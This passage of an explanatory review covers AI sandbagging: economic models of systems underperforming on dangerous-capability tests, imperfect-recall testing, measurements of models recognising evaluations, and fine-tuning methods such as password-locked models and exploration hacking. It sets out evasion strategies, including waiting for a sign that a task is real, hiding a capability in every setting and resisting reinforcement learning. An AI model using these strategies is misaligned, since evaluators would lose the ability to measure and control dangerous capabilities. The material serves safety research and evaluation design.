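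Tian also considers the opposite incentive, where two systems compete for one deployment and the better performer is more likely to get it. Both then put in effort they would otherwise avoid, even though it brings no immediate reward. Developers favour strong models when they test useful abilities, while the incentive to underperform arises when they test dangerous ones. A model that is good at computer security may face both incentives, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in.

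Scores can still be informative when systems underperform. If every system in Tian's example underperforms by 0.5, an evaluator that knows this can add 0.5 to each score and recover the capability of any system that scores above zero. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies the case where this correction fails because agents differ in how strongly they respond to incentives. A score of 0.3 might then come from a weak system that doesn't care about deployment or from a strong one that cares a lot.

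Their examples include borrowers who improve their credit scores and websites that try to climb the search rankings. Those agents push their scores up, but the mathematics is the same for an AI that pushes its score down. The evaluator wants the strictness of its restrictions to match the system's capability, and it bases that strictness on the score with some weight. Each system lowers its score by that weight times its own sensitivity to being restricted. Suppose sensitivity varies as much as capability and is unrelated to it. If the evaluator corrects for the average shortfall, its loss (the average squared mismatch between strictness and capability, in units of the variance of capability) depends on the weight as follows:

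| Weight on the score | How the evaluator arrives at it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest scores | 0.32 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody will respond to the rule | 1.00 |

An evaluator that keeps updating the weight settles at 0.68, the weight that fits the scores systems produce in response to it. With a slightly lower weight, the evaluator uses the scores only a little less well, but systems distort them less, so the evaluator gains overall. Frankel and Kartik assume that strictness changes linearly with the score, and prove that whenever updating settles on a single positive weight, the best weight is lower.

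Committing reduces the loss here only from 0.32 to 0.29. Most of the improvement comes from recognising that systems will respond to the rule, which requires no commitment. As in the example with caps, the squared loss makes these figures a poor guide to catastrophic capabilities.

### Could an evaluator leave results unused?

The evaluator will find it hard to keep to the lower weight of 0.59. Once systems respond to it by distorting their scores less, the scores become more reliable, and the evaluator would do better to use a weight of 0.74. If systems expect the evaluator to raise the weight, they distort more from the start and the weight returns to 0.68.

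Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner can never lose from being able to commit, because it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit. The planner may be free to change the scheme at any time, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Writing a plan that covers many years and many factories is expensive. A full commitment would also have to specify in advance how the planner would respond to anything it might learn along the way.

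All of these reasons apply to AI developers. New managers can revise a safety policy, and threats change from year to year. Developers are also most tempted to break the promise when the result is most alarming. If a developer learned that its model could help build a biological weapon, it could hardly ignore this when deciding whether to release the model, and most people would not want it to.

An evaluator could make the promise more believable by keeping results from the people who decide on deployment. An outside institute might test models for research and publish only averages across many models. If the models believed in this separation, the tests could give researchers more accurate scores for studying how capabilities develop, but a developer couldn't use the averages to judge whether a particular model was safe to release.

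Governments do leave some information of this kind unused. Freixas and colleagues observe that a tax authority learns about people's abilities over time and could in principle set a separate tax schedule for each person, but generally doesn't. They don't settle on a reason. One possible explanation is that tax schedules are set in law and apply to everyone, so an official can't change one person's rate after seeing their income. A regulator could likewise fix the rules for a whole class of models, as Frankel and Kartik propose for markets where competition stops any single firm from underusing its data. This would have the same drawback as a common cap, since the rule would be too strict for some models and too loose for others.

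### If the AI does not care about later deployment

One objection is that these models assume their conclusion by giving the AI a stake in what happens after the test. This is mathematically correct, since the shortfall in Tian's formula disappears if V or δ is zero, and in the factory example a manager about to retire has no reason to make only one unit. If a system cares only about its current task, its developer can test it repeatedly and act on every result without creating a ratchet effect.

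But an agent can have a stake in its deployment without wanting to survive. Dyer and colleagues allow that their agent might have learned in training to help whoever is prompting it, even when this endangers others. Such an agent would value a longer deployment because it could then help more people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on a broader argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Deployment can provide resources such as computing power, tools and access to users. The objection therefore holds for systems whose goals end with the task.

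The ratchet effect also depends on who bears the later restrictions. A factory usually still operates the following year, but a developer may replace a model within months, in which case a high score mainly leads to tighter rules for the model's successor. A model whose only goal is its own deployment then has little to gain by hiding its capabilities. A model whose goal is an outcome in the world might still hide them to keep its successor less restricted, if it expects the successor to pursue the same outcome.

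Repeated testing could even produce low scores in models with no foresight. Suppose a developer tries many variants of a model, withdraws those with high scores on dangerous tasks and builds the next generation from the rest. It will keep the weak variants, but also any capable ones that happen to underperform on the tests, much as farmers unintentionally favoured weeds that looked like crops. Mohseni models a similar process, in which AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of the others unless somebody reliably sanctions them. A promise to ignore future results would not change how a model selected in this way behaves. The developer would have to stop choosing variants by their scores, or find a test that exposes the hidden ability before the next round of selection.

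## Tests that cannot be told from real use

In all the games so far, the AI knows when it is being tested, so it can hide a capability from the evaluator and use it after release. An AI that couldn't tell a test from real work would have to act the same way in both. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out how much an evaluator could gain from this. Their model concerns whether an AI will behave well rather than what it can do, so its results only partly apply to sandbagging.

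### Several tests and one real task

An evaluator wants an AI to carry out a task, which the AI can do well or badly. An aligned AI prefers to do it well. A misaligned one prefers to do it badly, for example by hiding a flaw in a program. The evaluator doesn't know which kind it has, can't punish the AI and can't limit what it does on the real task. But it can run N simulated versions of the task first, and then decide whether to deploy the AI on the real one. The payoffs are:

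- Without deployment, everybody gets 0.
- If the AI behaves well on the real task, the evaluator gets G and a misaligned AI gets −1.
- If the AI behaves badly on the real task, the evaluator gets −1 and a misaligned AI gets R.

Nobody gains or loses anything from the tests themselves. The −1 means that a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than be deployed and behave well. Chen and colleagues chose this preference as a worst case.

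If the AI could recognise the tests, both types would behave well in all of them and the evaluator would learn nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore give the AI *imperfect recall*. It knows how the game works, but it can't remember how often it has faced the task, and nothing in the task shows whether the task is real. An evaluator can create this condition by running identical copies of an AI or resetting it after every test, which isn't possible with a human employee. The AI then can't follow a plan such as "behave well five times, then badly". It can only choose a probability x of behaving well, which applies every time.

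Suppose the evaluator deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned AI passes with probability xᴺ, and the real task is then worth (1 − x)R − x to it on average. Its expected payoff is

xᴺ[R − (R + 1)x].

An AI that always behaves well (x = 1) is sure to pass, but then gets −1. One that never does (x = 0) is never deployed. The best choice lies in between, where the slope of this expression, NRxᴺ⁻¹ − (N + 1)(R + 1)xᴺ, is zero:

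x = NR/[(N + 1)(R + 1)].

With R = 1 and a single test, x is 1/4, so a misaligned AI passes 25 per cent of the time. With five tests, x rises to 5/12, but the AI has to pass all five, which happens only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

Extra tests make the AI more careful, since any given task is more likely to be a test. But x always stays below R/(R + 1), because beyond that point deployment would have negative value for the AI. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of passing falls with every test the evaluator adds. An AI with more to gain takes more tests to catch. With R = 9, it passes a single test 45 per cent of the time, all five tests 24 per cent of the time, and all 20 tests about 5 per cent of the time.

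These results assume that the AI sticks to the plan it would have chosen at the outset. This may not hold, because a player that forgets its earlier moves can sometimes have reason to change plans partway through.

### Screening and disciplining

Chen and colleagues describe two ways the uncertainty helps the evaluator. Some misaligned AIs reveal themselves in a test (the screening effect), and those that pass still behave well some of the time on the real task (the disciplining effect).

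An evaluator breaks even on deploying an AI it knows is misaligned if the AI behaves well with probability 1/(G + 1). The AI is willing to behave well with probability at most R/(R + 1). If RG is 1 or less, the AI won't behave well often enough for the evaluator to gain by deploying it, so the evaluator can't do better than to screen out every misaligned AI. If RG is above 1, the evaluator can gain by deploying misaligned AIs as well, as long as it keeps them disciplined.

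Suppose G is 3, R is 1 and half of all AIs are misaligned. Perfect screening gives the evaluator 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average. The evaluator could instead promise to deploy any AI that behaves well in just under half of a very large number of tests. A misaligned AI would then behave well about half the time, in the tests and on the real task, and would almost certainly pass. Deploying a misaligned AI would be worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to the evaluator, which raises the average to 2.

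The evaluator gets this extra 0.5 only if it commits in advance. If it could choose at the end, it would deploy such an AI whatever the test results, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to behave well. Screening needs no such commitment, because an evaluator that has seen a bad act already wants to withhold deployment, and one that has seen a long enough clean record wants to deploy.

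An evaluator could also leave the AI's memory alone and keep it guessing by drawing the number of tests at random. With commitment this works just as well. Without commitment it is useless, because an AI that has counted as many tests as the evaluator could possibly run knows that the next task is real. Both types can behave well until then, so the clean record gives the evaluator no information, and it does no better than if it had decided without testing. In the example, with a large number of tests, the evaluator's best average payoffs are:

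| | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot remember earlier tests | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| AI remembers, number of tests is random | 2.0 | 1.0 |

### Clues that a task is real

Few simulations are perfect, so the AI may notice clues about whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still screen out misaligned AIs, provided that every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. A misaligned AI has to behave badly after at least one kind of clue, or deployment would be worth nothing to it. With enough tests, it will eventually see that clue and behave badly during a test.

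The number of tests needed can be large, though. If R = 1 and a clue is right 80 per cent of the time, both in tests and in real use, a misaligned AI passes five tests 33 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent without a clue. It passes 20 tests less than 3 per cent of the time. If the clue is right 99 per cent of the time, the AI passes 100 tests 37 per cent of the time.

The theorem doesn't cover a clue that never appears in a test. An AI that expects such a clue can behave perfectly until it sees one.

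### The coding assistant

Kovařík and colleagues, who include all three economists behind the imperfect-recall model, apply this reasoning to their coding assistant. As before, the initial probability of misalignment is 50% and the company runs 1,000 tests. If the assistant writes no insecure code in the tests, the company releases it and uses it 10,000 times. After release, a misaligned assistant gets a payoff of 1 for each insecure program. In the simplest version, it gets 0 for a secure one, so behaving well only means forgoing the 1.

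If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, its best plan is to write insecure code in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, in which case it leaves about ten vulnerabilities in the company's software. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 to 27 per cent. That is much weaker evidence than the company would have if the assistant ignored testing, but the tests also limit the damage, because an assistant that recognised every test could make all 10,000 programs insecure.

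Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees proof that a task is real and otherwise sees nothing informative. They describe its best strategy as waiting for a "green flag". In this example, even if only one real task in 1,000 contains such proof, and no test ever does, the assistant does best to write secure code whenever it is unsure. It then passes every test and misbehaves only in the ten or so real tasks that it recognises.

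| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure programs after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code in 1% of tasks regardless | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 27% | About 10 |
| Recognises 1 real task in 1,000 | 100% | 50% | About 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

More testing doesn't help against an assistant that waits for a flag that appears only in real tasks. Even if the company ran 10,000 tests, waiting would be worthwhile if just one in 10,000 real tasks had the flag.

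This patience depends on the AI losing nothing by behaving well. Under the harsher payoffs in Chen and colleagues' model, with R = 1, the AI loses as much from each good act on a real task as it gains from a bad one. With many tests, it would then wait for a flag only if it expected to recognise at least half of all real tasks. The evaluator therefore needs to know both how much an AI loses by waiting and how often it can recognise real use.

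A safety case built on such tests also relies on the evaluator noticing bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, in which the assistant does as much harm as it can without any risk of detection. If the assistant prefers this to complying, it will never comply.

### From bad behaviour to hidden capability

This becomes a model of capability testing if an incapable system replaces the aligned AI and a capable system replaces the misaligned one. The incapable system never displays a dangerous capability because it has none. For the capable system, using the capability corresponds to the bad act and hiding it corresponds to the good act. The evaluator refuses open deployment after a single display.

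If the capable system can't tell tests from real use, it can hide the capability in tests only by giving it up in real use too. For example, a system that wants to break into other computers after release must either attempt some break-ins during testing as well or never attempt any. The formula for x gives the best compromise. More tests then catch more of these systems.

An AI that behaves well everywhere does no harm, but one that hides a capability everywhere still has it. This difference is largest when the system values deployment for its own sake. Chen and colleagues show that if a misaligned AI would rather be deployed and behave well than not be deployed, testing can keep it behaving well permanently. If a bad act is worth 10 to it and a good one 1, nine tests are enough. This is the ideal result for an alignment test, because the evaluator gets G from every AI it deploys.

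Now suppose that open deployment is worth 1 to a capable system if it never uses its capability and 10 if it does. By the same arithmetic, the system hides the capability in all nine tests and in every real task afterwards. The evaluator wrongly records it as incapable, although for now it does no more damage than an incapable system would. The capable system in the two-type game likewise gained V from open deployment whether or not it used its capability.

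The mistake becomes dangerous if the system later sees a conclusive sign of real use. A system that needs its capability for only one attack can wait a long time for such a sign. It loses little by hiding the capability in the meantime, so it resembles the patient coding assistant more than the AI that suffers from every good act.

A person can also bring out the capability by stealing the model's weights, or downloading them if the developer has published them, and retraining the model until it does what they want. This misuse doesn't require the model to have any plans for the capability. A model with no interest in growing pathogens loses nothing by hiding its knowledge of them in every conversation, and more realistic tests would not change that.

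Such tests are also hard to build. Chen and colleagues conclude that their scheme suits tasks that an evaluator can simulate convincingly and grade reliably, and that have consequences only when they are real. They suspect that more valuable tasks may be harder to simulate or grade. Few users would send a model a long series of multiple-choice questions about virology, so the format alone can reveal a test. A simulated company network is closer to real work, but it has to look real to a model that is good at inspecting networks.

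High scores stay informative even if the AI spots every test, as Kovařík and colleagues note, so recognition undermines only the low ones.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness by showing models transcripts of models at work and asking which ones come from tests. The usual score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

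*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well nine leading models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the best score in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

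These scores depend on how researchers collect the material and phrase the question. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, and that all the models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use. They treat the scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes that models answer honestly, and a model that sandbags on dangerous capabilities could also sandbag on a test of whether it recognises tests. Li and colleagues say nobody has yet checked for this.

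Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness*. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An evaluator who searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which the model recognised a test.

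Anthropic translated models' internal activity into text and found signs that the models recognised they were being tested on about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was 16 per cent for a test of destructive coding and under 1 per cent for real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 itself mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

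According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. The rate was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures come from cheema (2026), who complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

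### What recognition does to behaviour

When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals of test awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same with real users.

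*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a programming environment tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

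OpenAI found the opposite pattern when its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended heavily on what they thought the test measured. When the model correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 22.8 per cent when it thought it had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, which called for the opposite response. The tests only approximately matched the real cases.

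These findings show that models often recognise tests and that this can change what they do, so an evaluator can't assume that its tests look like real use. But none of them shows a model scoring low on a dangerous-capability test because it recognised the test. A score of 0.89 corresponds to about 80 per cent accuracy if the ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. In the earlier example, 20 tests still caught almost every misaligned AI when the clue was that accurate. But that calculation assumes the AI's errors are independent from one test to the next. If the AI recognises a whole set of tests by their shared format, running more of them does little to help catch it.

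If a model hides its ability until it sees a sign that a task is real, how well it tells tests from real use on average matters less than how often real use carries a sign that no test has. Nobody has published a measurement of this, but two of the figures bear on it. If a model assigned equal probability to a test and a real task, and detected signs of testing at the rates Anthropic found for SWE-bench and real conversations, detecting no such sign would raise its confidence that the task is real only to about 57 per cent. OpenAI's models remarked that they were being tested in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases, compared with 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases. A model that often mistakes real work for a test has reason to keep hiding its ability during real work too.

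This advantage may not last. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can fail, because a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

An evaluator can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing results from tests with results from real use, as OpenAI did. The evaluator has to keep the two sets of results separate. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over both can't reveal a difference, since a model that always succeeds in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that succeeds half the time in each. The comparison is much harder for dangerous capabilities, because few real tasks call for them and a system that hides such a capability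 everywhere would perform the same in both settings.

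## Fine-tuning as a way to force a capability into view

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. It may bring out even a capability that a model hides everywhere, because it changes the model rather than its incentives. Each training step adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. If this works, the model performs the task even when the detection rate is far too low to deter hiding.

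An evaluator with access to a model's weights can train a copy, test it and delete it without changing the original. The copy's score helps estimate what the original can do.

### Demonstrations and graded attempts

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the evaluator trains the model on demonstrations, which are tasks with good answers already written, to make those answers more probable. The model's behavior during training doesn't affect which answers it learns from, but the evaluator needs a person or another model that can already do the task to supply them.

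In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts the tasks, the evaluator grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The evaluator only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than producing one. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can break into a server could check automatically whether each attempt got in, without knowing how to break in itself. But the model now produces its own training material. If it avoids good answers, the evaluator has nothing to reward, so the model's strategy matters again.

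### Models locked with a password

An evaluator who trains a model and sees no improvement can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the training failed to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding the abilities on purpose. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Researchers can measure the hidden ability with the password, then test how much of it each training method recovers without the password.

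To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model and a weak one, and build a training set from two kinds of example:

- a problem on its own, paired with the weak model's answer;
- a problem with the password before and after it, paired with the strong model's answer.

Greenblatt and colleagues then trained a copy of the strong model's base version on this mixture. In most experiments the strong model had about 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. They had first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that the locked model would make a genuine but poor attempt at each problem instead of producing nonsense.

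The main experiments covered writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The MMLU experiments used the correct answers instead of the strong model's.

### How many demonstrations it takes

For the three tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 was not much better than training on 4. Multiple choice required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

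The good demonstrations for programming and maths came from GPT-4, so the evaluator did not need to know how the locked model would have solved the problems. But adding more demonstrations did not make up for poor quality. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out dangerous capabilities. Explanations of faulty code stayed below the hidden level even with good demonstrations, probably because the model could not imitate those demonstrations well.

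Fine-tuning also unlocked abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Demonstrations from one branch of maths unlocked the others, and demonstrations of easy problems unlocked hard ones. In a model with locks on both programming and maths, demonstrations of one unlocked the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Transfer between the subjects in MMLU was less consistent.

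An evaluator might therefore be able to unlock knowledge of weapons without writing any demonstrations about weapons. But in these experiments the lock also covered the subjects of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a subject outside the original lock, the training was not very effective. A model that answers ordinary chemistry questions openly and hides only what it knows about nerve agents may therefore be hard to unlock with harmless examples.

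### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without good demonstrations, by grading their answers. In one method, expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. After 50 rounds, the model had recovered most of its hidden performance on programming and on explaining faulty code. It recovered less in maths because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at maths, so it produced few correct solutions to learn from. When the researchers replaced the weak model with one that output random text, reinforcement learning could not recover the ability at all.

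If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 100, a training round of 640 attempts contains about six successes to build on. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance of even one success in 50 such rounds is about 3 per cent. Without a success, the grades can't steer the model towards one. A model that can't do the task and a model that never tries would then produce the same flat scores.

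In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study exploration hacking, in which a model exploits this weakness by strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives the example of a model that has found an unknown security flaw in Linux while learning from its source code. If the model never uses the flaw during training, no reward can reinforce its use. Redwood expects exploration hacking to be harder for a model that doesn't know which actions would earn a reward, or when good answers differ only slightly from bad ones, because the model might then succeed by accident.

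Jang and colleagues found that specially trained models could resist reinforcement learning on biology and programming tasks while keeping their performance on other tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning overcame this resistance because it supplies good answers regardless of what the model generates. On questions about hazardous biology, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent, which matched a model trained with reinforcement learning without the lock. On programming tasks, even the strongly resistant models recovered after about 100 steps. The researchers took the demonstrations from a smaller model and kept only its best work.

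Jang and colleagues could also detect the resistance. A separate language model that read only the final answers could tell the resisting models from smaller models that were actually weak. Adding moderate random noise to the weights also helped with detection, because it temporarily raised the scores that the models were suppressing, while their other scores only fell.

These successes may not carry over to a more careful model. The resisting models wrote in their reasoning that they planned to underperform. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that complete examples of good work may not be available for the tasks that matter most.

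### Combining the two methods

A few demonstrations may be enough to get reinforcement learning started. Redwood suggests first training an untrusted model on the best of many attempts by a weaker model that the developer trusts. If the untrusted model then succeeds more often, reinforcement learning has successes to reward, and each further success makes the model less likely to hide its capability. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in their password-locked models, where reinforcement learning often reached high performance in fewer steps when combined with demonstrations of middling quality.

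*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests the case where the evaluator is less capable than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, one team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90 per cent of cases. A second team tried to restore its performance with help only from two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. The tasks were maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together could reliably bring out the hidden ability.

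But this worked only when the model couldn't distinguish training from deployment, according to a summary from MATS, a research training programme that took part in the work. A model that could tell them apart could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of recognisable tests, because the model may learn to give good answers only during training.

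### Locks that are harder to remove

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. They also tested tougher models whose lock was reinforced by *circuit-breaking*, extra training that diverts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting brought out some of the hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

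Le and colleagues then built eleven password-locked models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent of the gap between performance with and without the password. A figure above 100 means that the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the locked model given its password. Random noise, which had helped Jang and colleagues, recovered at most 3 per cent.

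When Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking to a password lock, none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 per cent. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four percentage points of its original level when given the password. Removing the circuit-breaking component restored the ordinary lock. An evaluator without the password might have concluded that the model was incapable.

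Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got a rather different pattern from the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. They compared prompting with two standard forms of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They also tried a targeted method of their own, which retrains only the parts of the model whose connections change most when it sandbags. The average accuracy, in per cent, was:

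| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-tuned model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Targeted training | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt. It was also unreliable, and the results of full fine-tuning on the base model had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between runs. On the circuit-broken base model, however, fine-tuning did far better than the five examples.

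The choice of demonstrations may explain part of the conflict with Le and colleagues' results. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from 400 MMLU questions they had set aside, while the released models hide answers about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that demonstrations from outside the locked subjects work poorly. But this doesn't explain why the same training succeeded on the circuit-broken base model.

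Evaluators should try several methods and take the best result, because a low score may only mean that the method failed. A high score from any one method shows that the model already had the ability, provided the training didn't teach it the task.

### What a failed attempt rules out

If a model still scores low after fine-tuning, whether an evaluator can conclude that it is incapable depends on how good the training demonstrations were. Redwood explains that training on good demonstrations brings a model up to the level of the demonstrations or the limit of its ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. If a model trained on chess grandmasters' moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at that level before. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been better than one all along. To rule out expert-level hacking, an evaluator therefore needs expert-level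 demonstrations.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the other assumptions behind such a conclusion:

- A model that would hide its ability in the test also hides it during training, so that the training can act on this behaviour.
- Hiding leads to a worse result in training, which means that the demonstrations or grades must be good enough to penalise it.
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises, using no more examples than the evaluator can afford.
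- The test tasks resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the evaluator to estimate the risk from the scores.

When an evaluator has only a few tasks, training a model on some of them may not reveal an ability it hides on the others. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks measures whether copies of the model can secretly cooperate. If the model hides only this ability, the training tasks will not expose the sandbagging, and a low test score will not show whether the model lacks the ability. The evaluator could train the model on secret cooperation directly, but that might teach the model to do it.

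A model might also recognize that it did not write the demonstrations. Language models can often detect when someone else wrote part of their output, partly because they have learned to predict their own next word. A sandbagging model could then continue other people's good answers competently but still underperform when it writes an answer from the beginning. Redwood suggests mixing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points so the model can't predict who will write the next word.

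The evaluator has the least evidence to work with when no human can demonstrate the task. For example, a model that has read much of the internet might identify the owner of an anonymous account from the writing style, which a tester in a hurry would be unlikely to manage. People can partly compensate by spending more time, such as a week writing or grading an answer that the model produces in five minutes. That stops working once the model is so far ahead that they can't recognise a good answer. Reinforcement learning may then teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes instead of revealing what it can do.

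Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can lead an evaluator to underestimate a model, even on tasks that people do well. A model trained to work as humans do may perform worse than it would with its own methods, which can be quite different. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

Training may be unable to draw out some abilities. Redwood imagines a model that can keep learning while it works on a single task for a month. The model might have acquired this ability by generalising from shorter tasks, and developers might have no workable way to train on tasks that long. A model could easily hide such an ability, and developers would struggle to force it out.

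Elicitation is also used to estimate what people could make a model do. Redwood treats this as a comparison of skill and effort. If a team of 100 full-time testers can't elicit a capability, a lone terrorist probably can't either. But no team can match everyone who might work on a model after its weights are public, especially as training methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the evaluation when better methods appear and restrict the model if necessary, but it can't recall published weights.

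### When training teaches the skill

A score that rises after training doesn't prove that the model was hiding a skill, because the model may have learned it from the demonstrations. Redwood distinguishes an ability that a model already has from one that it could acquire with training.

Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. By their definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Demonstrations can also supply the capability. One worked answer can't contain much virology, so if a model can suddenly answer hundreds of varied virology questions after seeing it, the model must already have had most of the knowledge. The same improvement after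 thousands of worked answers is much weaker evidence of what the model knew before.

Even one example can teach a model something useful, such as how to lay out an answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a single demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. Measures against exploration hacking have the same side effect, because pushing a model to try new approaches may teach it something it did not know.

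How much it matters whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one depends on how the evaluator will use the score. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the distinction hardly matters when the skill is easy to teach, because anybody could run the same training. If outsiders will never be able to train the model, counting a newly taught skill overstates the risk and may lead to unnecessary restrictions. The distinction matters most to an evaluator that penalises concealment, because treating every large improvement as proof of sandbagging will punish honest models that learn quickly.

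### Is an artificial lock a fair stand-in?

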